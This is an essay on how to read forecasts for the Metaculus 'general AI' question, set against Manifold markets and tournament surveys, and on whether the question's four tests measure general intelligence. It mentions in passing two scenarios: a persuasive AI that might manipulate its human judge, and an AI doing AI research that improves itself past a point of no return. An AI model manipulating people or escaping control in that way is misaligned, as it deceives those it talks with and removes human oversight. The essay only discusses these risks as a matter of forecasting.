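Forecasts for general AI are lopsided because the event can come only a few years before 2030 but many decades after it. In February 2025, Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of April 2030, and its average can be roughly calculated from the published quartiles. The table uses the middle of each period for the first three parts of the forecast. The average of 2052 for the fourth part is a guess, and the last part counts as 2100 because Manifold's scale ends there.

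| Part of the forecast | Probability | Average year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2026 | 25% | 2026 |
| October 2026 to April 2030 | 25% | 2028.5 |
| April 2030 to April 2038 | 25% | 2034.3 |
| April 2038 to December 2199 | 23.3% | 2052 |
| After December 2199 | 1.7% | 2100 |

The overall average is 2036.0. Any guess between 2045 and 2060 for the fourth part would put the average between 2034 and 2038. An earlier copy of Manifold's page, from April 2025, gave an expected date of 2036.04. The traders could therefore have held nearly the same beliefs as Metaculus users, even though the two headline dates are six years apart. Manifold's page gives only the one number, which is not enough to show that they did.

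A more basic reason not to rely on Manifold's date is that few people seem to have traded on it. The page shows a count of 23, almost certainly the number of traders, while Metaculus has about 1,900 forecasters. The count was the same in April 2025 and April 2026, so it seems nobody new joined in that year. Manifold's expected date moved by only four months in that time, while the Metaculus median moved by years. Manifold's date more likely barely moved because hardly anyone was trading than because good and bad news about AI cancelled out.

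The sums are also small. The total traded appears to be 12,000 units of Manifold's play money, the larger of two amounts on the page. Users cannot turn this money into cash, but Manifold (2022) let them donate it to charity at 100 units to the dollar, a rate at which the total would be worth $120. Manifold also warns people who create numerical questions that small bets can move the number a lot if the range is too wide, and this question's range runs to 2100. A trader who thought 2036 was wrong could have changed it with a small bet, but might have had to wait many years for the reward.

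Manifold's copy also keeps the old minimum of 75% in every exam subject, so a trader who read it literally would have had reason to choose a later date.

### The same forecasters under other definitions

The tournament's participants also answered questions about several definitions of general AI, and their dates depended on the definition. One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those figures reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years later than their date for the four tests. The same method gives about 2056 for the experts, ten years later than their date for the tests.

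After the tournament, the institute surveyed participants about AGI and "transformative AI", defining both in economic terms. AGI was cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the economy to a comparable degree. Transformative AI meant that the world economy in some year was more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

| What has to happen | Superforecasters | Experts |
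|---|---|---|
| One system meets the four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 50% by 2077 | about 50% by 2056 |
| AI can replace human labour | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The typical superforecaster thus expected a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test, the exam and the coding problems by 2060, yet gave only a 13% chance that AI could replace human labour ten years later. These views are compatible because a system might do well on all four tests and still be unable to nurse a patient or run a building site, or be too expensive to replace people. More people answered the survey than the question about the four tests, so some of the difference may come from who responded. But the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, mostly after ChatGPT appeared, which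 should have made the answers more optimistic about AI.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. The superforecasters in the survey gave a median probability of 3.8% for the same 15% growth by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. Growth by 2070 is also growth by 2100, so at least some of them gave contradictory answers. About 26% of the superforecasters also thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

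One group of forecasters can give an earlier date than another even when its definition is stricter. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, forecast when a machine would pass a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. That conversation is harder than the tournament's, although the definition includes no exam or coding problems. The team gave a 31% chance of success by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which implies a median of about 2042, well before the superforecasters' date of 2060.

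## Whether the requirements measure general intelligence

A system that met all four requirements could probably do many other things, unless its developers had trained it specifically for these tests. Critics call the requirements too weak because none of them covers weeks of independent work, and too strict because an AI could replace office workers without being able to build a model car; both criticisms can be right. Another complaint is that forecasters may be predicting when AI will meet their own idea of AGI rather than when it will pass the four tests.

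### Short tests and long jobs

The conversation, the exam and the coding problems don't test the sustained work of an office job, where an employee has to remember in March what a client wanted in January, notice that a plan is failing and change it. The conversation lasts two hours. The exam and the coding problems take longer in total, but each question is independent, so the system doesn't need to remember one when it starts the next.

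David Mathers, a regular commenter on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), objected that an AI might complete every task in both Metaculus questions and still be unable to replace most knowledge workers, because it couldn't handle long-running work. Someone could therefore expect the questions to resolve within a few years and still think that full automation of office work is far away.

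The model car is a partial exception because building it takes days of work. But the guide contains the plan, so the robot never has to decide what to build or whether to abandon the project.

Some later comments on the forum discuss a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Mathers tentatively thought that an AI able to complete two-day tasks 80% of the time would still be unable to do many things. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, pointed out that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. Building the model Ferrari that the question requires is also a short project by that standard.

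The usual reply is that the four tasks are a sample. Greg Colbourn, who supports pausing AI development, argued on the forum that a unified system able to do such different things would have to be general enough to do many others. The user fergusq answered that a developer could still train one network on exactly the required tasks, and that extra training on one task can make a network worse at unrelated ones.

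Colbourn accepted the point but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this, although it already looked possible for the easier question's tasks. That observation helps defend the requirements, because passing is stronger evidence of general intelligence when developers haven't aimed at the tests. Suppose there are 100 general systems and 100 narrow ones, and 90 of the general systems would pass. If developers ignore the tests, perhaps one narrow system passes by luck, so 90 of the 91 systems that pass are general. If developers train the narrow systems for the tests and 60 of them pass, only 90 of the 150 systems that pass are general, or 60%.

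The tests' lack of commercial value may delay a demonstration, but it has the advantage of giving developers little reason to train for these tasks. Publicity might change that, and fergusq would not be surprised if a laboratory built a system for these tests just to get media attention for its supposed AGI.

Progress outside the tests also weakens the objection. By 2026 programmers were leaving AI agents to work on large projects unsupervised, so a system that qualifies in 2030 will probably be quite persistent, even though the rules require little persistence. The rules require even less ability to learn, since they allow unlimited training on all four tasks.

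The creator of a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, was also worried about learning, and suspected that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities for itself might still qualify. After the Metaculus question resolves, the creator will settle the market as "yes" if it seems absurd to call the qualifying system AGI, and as "no" if the label seems reasonable. In doubtful cases, the creator may poll a few AI safety researchers. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether some basic limitation stops the system from doing things like running a company or developing medicines, or whether it only needs more computing power and resources.

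In April 2026 the market price implied a 76% chance of "yes". Only seven people had traded, and the larger of the two sums on the page was 170 units of play money, worth $1.70 at Manifold's old rate for charity donations. The price is little more than a few users' opinion of how one person will feel about a system that doesn't exist yet.

### Robot hands and office work

A company could sell an AI that did the work of lawyers, programmers and accountants while the general AI question stayed open because no robot could place a 3 mm screw. Mathers also thought that a system able to automate all knowledge work would be transformative even if it couldn't control a robot body. Anyone who uses the Metaculus date as a warning of major economic change could get it too late.

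Alvin Ånestrand reached a similar conclusion when he compared AGI forecasts in early 2025. Traders on Manifold gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, using a definition that covered only intellectual tasks, while the Metaculus median was around the middle of 2030. Ånestrand thought the different definitions might explain the gap, and considered Manifold's closer to what AGI means. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the robot requirement, because the sites have different users and Manifold's definition leaves more to judgement.

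The exam is also too strict for a test of human-level intelligence. Its threshold suits a team of specialists, and hardly anyone could meet it alone. Colbourn made the same complaint about ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles for comparing AI with people. Individuals solve about 60% of the puzzles on average, but the reported human score is 100% because it comes from panels of at least two people.

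Mathers, who has an Oxford doctorate, tried one of these puzzles and couldn't solve it in a few minutes. Mathers is, like other people, a general intelligence, so solving every puzzle can't be necessary for general intelligence. Building the model car can't be necessary either, because a person who loses the use of both hands can no longer build it but is just as intelligent as before.

Some common definitions of advanced AI include physical work, which supports having a robot requirement. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues mainly define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across many fields. They also discuss "high-level machine intelligence", a term used in expert surveys for machines that outperform people at every task. Nursing, plumbing and building are all economically valuable. By these definitions the robot requirement is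 lenient, because it covers only one job, assembling a model car on a table with printed instructions.

This is a good reason to include a physical task. But the task could make the date less useful to readers who mainly want to know when AI will transform office work, research or government, because the robotics requirement could be met long after all of that had happened. The size of this problem depends on how soon good robots would follow. The model car hardly affects the date if an AI that can do all knowledge work solves robotics in six months, but the date could be badly misleading if factories need ten years to develop and produce better robot hands.

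### Which question forecasters are answering

Mathers made the complaint about forecasters in a discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted AGI around 2027. The Metaculus medians were then 2027 for weakly general AI and 2032 for general AI. Another user thought those dates were unreasonably early under the rules as written, partly because a judge could identify a commercial chatbot by asking it to break its terms of service. The user thought forecasters on a leading site should read the rules, and considered it a bad sign if they were relying on their feelings about AGI.

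Mathers called both questions bad and thought it was unclear whether people were forecasting the written criteria or their own idea of AGI. But Mathers objected to judging the whole community by how one or two commenters reacted to Aschenbrenner.

Early forecast dates are weak evidence that forecasters ignored the rules. A forecaster might read the rules in full and still choose an early date, thinking that a developer could easily remove the refusals or that robots would improve quickly. The user's argument would convince only people who already think the tests are hard.

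The suggestions that users vote on beside the forecast are slight evidence for the looser reading. None of the first six in Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026 is specifically about robots, Turing tests or the two benchmarks. However, a loss of funding or a shortage of chips would delay any kind of advanced AI, so a careful reader of the rules could also have voted for those suggestions.

If forecasters are divided between the two readings, the median may represent neither group's view. Suppose three people forecast when AI will pass the written tests and choose 2031, 2034 and 2040, while three others forecast when AI will be able to do most office work and choose 2027, 2028 and 2029. The combined median is 2030, which is later than every date in the second group and earlier than every date in the first. That date would be hard to interpret, but if both groups moved their dates two years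 earlier, the median would too, and the change would still show that people expected faster progress. fergusq's claim that a forecast with such mixed interpretations couldn't support any argument therefore goes too far.

Metaculus could test how much the rules affect forecasts by recruiting new forecasters, giving half of them only the question's title and the other half the full criteria, and comparing their dates. If the two groups gave nearly the same dates, the rules would probably have little effect. The dates could also be similar because two effects cancelled out, with the robot requirement delaying the event and the narrowness of the tests bringing it forward, so it would help to vary one requirement at a time.

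Metaculus could also ask its forecasters which requirement they expect AI to meet last. Those who answer the model car, and who change their dates after news about robots, are probably forecasting the written question, unlike people who can't name the requirements. News about only one requirement would be especially useful for telling these groups apart. If a published result showed an AI passing the coding problems, for example, a forecaster who thinks the robot is the remaining obstacle should hardly change their date, but someone with a looser idea of AGI might.

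### How the rules could miss their purpose

Any exact test can be passed or failed for the wrong reasons. In the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Donald Hobson compared this to loopholes in laws. Someone who predicted in 1970 that future progress would be more in computers than in rockets would clearly have been right, but even now it is hard to define a measurement that captures that claim.

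Hobson lists ways the tests could go wrong, including accidents such as a spilled coffee, which the rules can handle fairly easily. The table shows some other cases and how the current rules could deal with them.

| What might happen | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers think it too dangerous to let the AI try to manipulate a judge | A capable system never takes the test | Company statement or committee vote |
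| The AI knows how to build the car, but the robot's hand is too crude | A capable system fails | Better hardware |
| The AI lacks ordinary knowledge of what a screwdriver is for | An otherwise able system fails | None, and arguably none is needed |
| The judge comes from an isolated tribe and doesn't know what a computer is | A weak system passes | Administrators reject the test |
| Developers scan a judge's brain, predict every question and write the answers in advance | A list of answers passes | Administrators reject the test |
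| Precise scanners, excellent hardware and hand-written rules build the car | A specialized machine passes | The requirement for one unified system |

The brain scan is far-fetched, but it shows why one successful conversation may not prove much. The test is meant to reveal an ability to answer whatever a judge asks, which a list of prepared answers doesn't provide. The list would fail with a new judge, which is a practical reason to insist on the word "reliably".

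Hand-written rules for building the car are more plausible. Hobson imagined a machine that scans every part in three dimensions, searches for pieces that fit together and compares possible arrangements with the pictures in the guide. Very little of this would be useful outside model building. The rule against specialized sub-systems is meant to exclude joining such a machine to a language model that handles the conversation.

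The most awkward case is a developer that fears its own system, because a more persuasive AI gives the developer more reason not to test it on people. Hobson expected a developer to refuse to run an AI against a human mind with its precautions removed. A laboratory could start with volunteers, short sessions and people watching for manipulation. But a system good enough to worry its developers might then become publicly known through a safety report, without ever taking the two-hour test. There would also be no test if the developer had no interest in running one, which Hobson thought most likely.

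### When an ability exists and when someone shows it

The abilities will probably exist before the first public report of them, which sets the question's date. Developers may first develop them in separate systems, then combine them, and only later describe the result in enough detail for others to judge. The unpublished coding scores are already an example of this delay.

Developers' lack of interest in demonstrating the required abilities can greatly widen the forecast's range without changing its median. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the abilities will exist in 2029, thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer will demonstrate them that year, and expects that otherwise nobody will bother until 2040. The forecaster's median is 2029, but the upper quartile is 2040. A reader might mistake the late upper quartile for serious doubt about the technology.

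A company can also announce AGI before achieving it. In early 2025 Ånestrand compared several prediction markets for that year. The chance that OpenAI would announce AGI was 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi, but the chance that anyone would achieve it was only 14% on Manifold. Different traders and definitions could explain the gap, but Ånestrand would not have been surprised by an announcement made for marketing. The general AI question is better protected against such announcements than those markets, because a system's developers must credibly claim that it meets the specific requirements.

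An ability may be demonstrated long before it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions also affects the answers, so the 69-year gap is not entirely a forecast of slow adoption. Still, the general AI question is about a single public demonstration or report, and it could resolve while most people's jobs were unchanged.

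### Other ways to ask the question

The question could instead ask about a more important ability. Colbourn suggested AI that does AI research as well as the best employees of the leading companies. This would test long projects and leave out the model car requirement. But Colbourn thought such a system might improve itself so quickly that humanity would pass a point of no return before anyone resolved the question.

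fergusq also favoured asking directly about automated research, with measurable breakthroughs as the standard, but warned that the wording would need a lot of work. Metaculus has a question about AI that can build a programming system that can, in turn, write a speech-recognition system "from scratch". Users disagree about whether AI has already done enough. A coding model can download public datasets and write a standard training program in under 100 lines. That seems to satisfy the text, though not the apparent intention that AI should invent something new.

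Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that he expected many AGI forecasts to have at least a few years of slack, because people would argue about whether the event had happened. In May 2022 he could already imagine someone arguing that AGI existed. He preferred to forecast a "technological singularity", which he defined half-jokingly as capturing more than 1% of the sun's energy, and more seriously as something like energy capture doubling in a year.

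Events on that scale would be hard to miss, and Christiano thought such ambitious milestones would come within months of one another, so the choice between them would matter little. Jotto999, who wrote the post, was less sure, because industry might expand explosively in space while powerful incumbents kept change on Earth much slower. These milestones would also give little warning, because the world would already have changed beyond recognition by the time they were reached.

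Jotto999 suggested using a basket of questions that approach a vague idea from different directions, so that a loophole in one question would do less damage. For computers and rockets, the basket might compare the number of people who own a computer with the number who have flown in a rocket, and the falling cost of computation with the falling cost of lifting cargo into space.

Metaculus already has parts of such a basket for AI, with separate questions on long Turing tests, hard coding problems and robots that build computers. The largest gap is questions about long, independent work. Sarma and colleagues mention two developments as signs that governments should reconsider their plans: AI completing software projects that last several weeks without human help, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. Questions on these would help fill the gap. Neither development involves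 a robot, so both could happen before a robot can assemble the model Ferrari.
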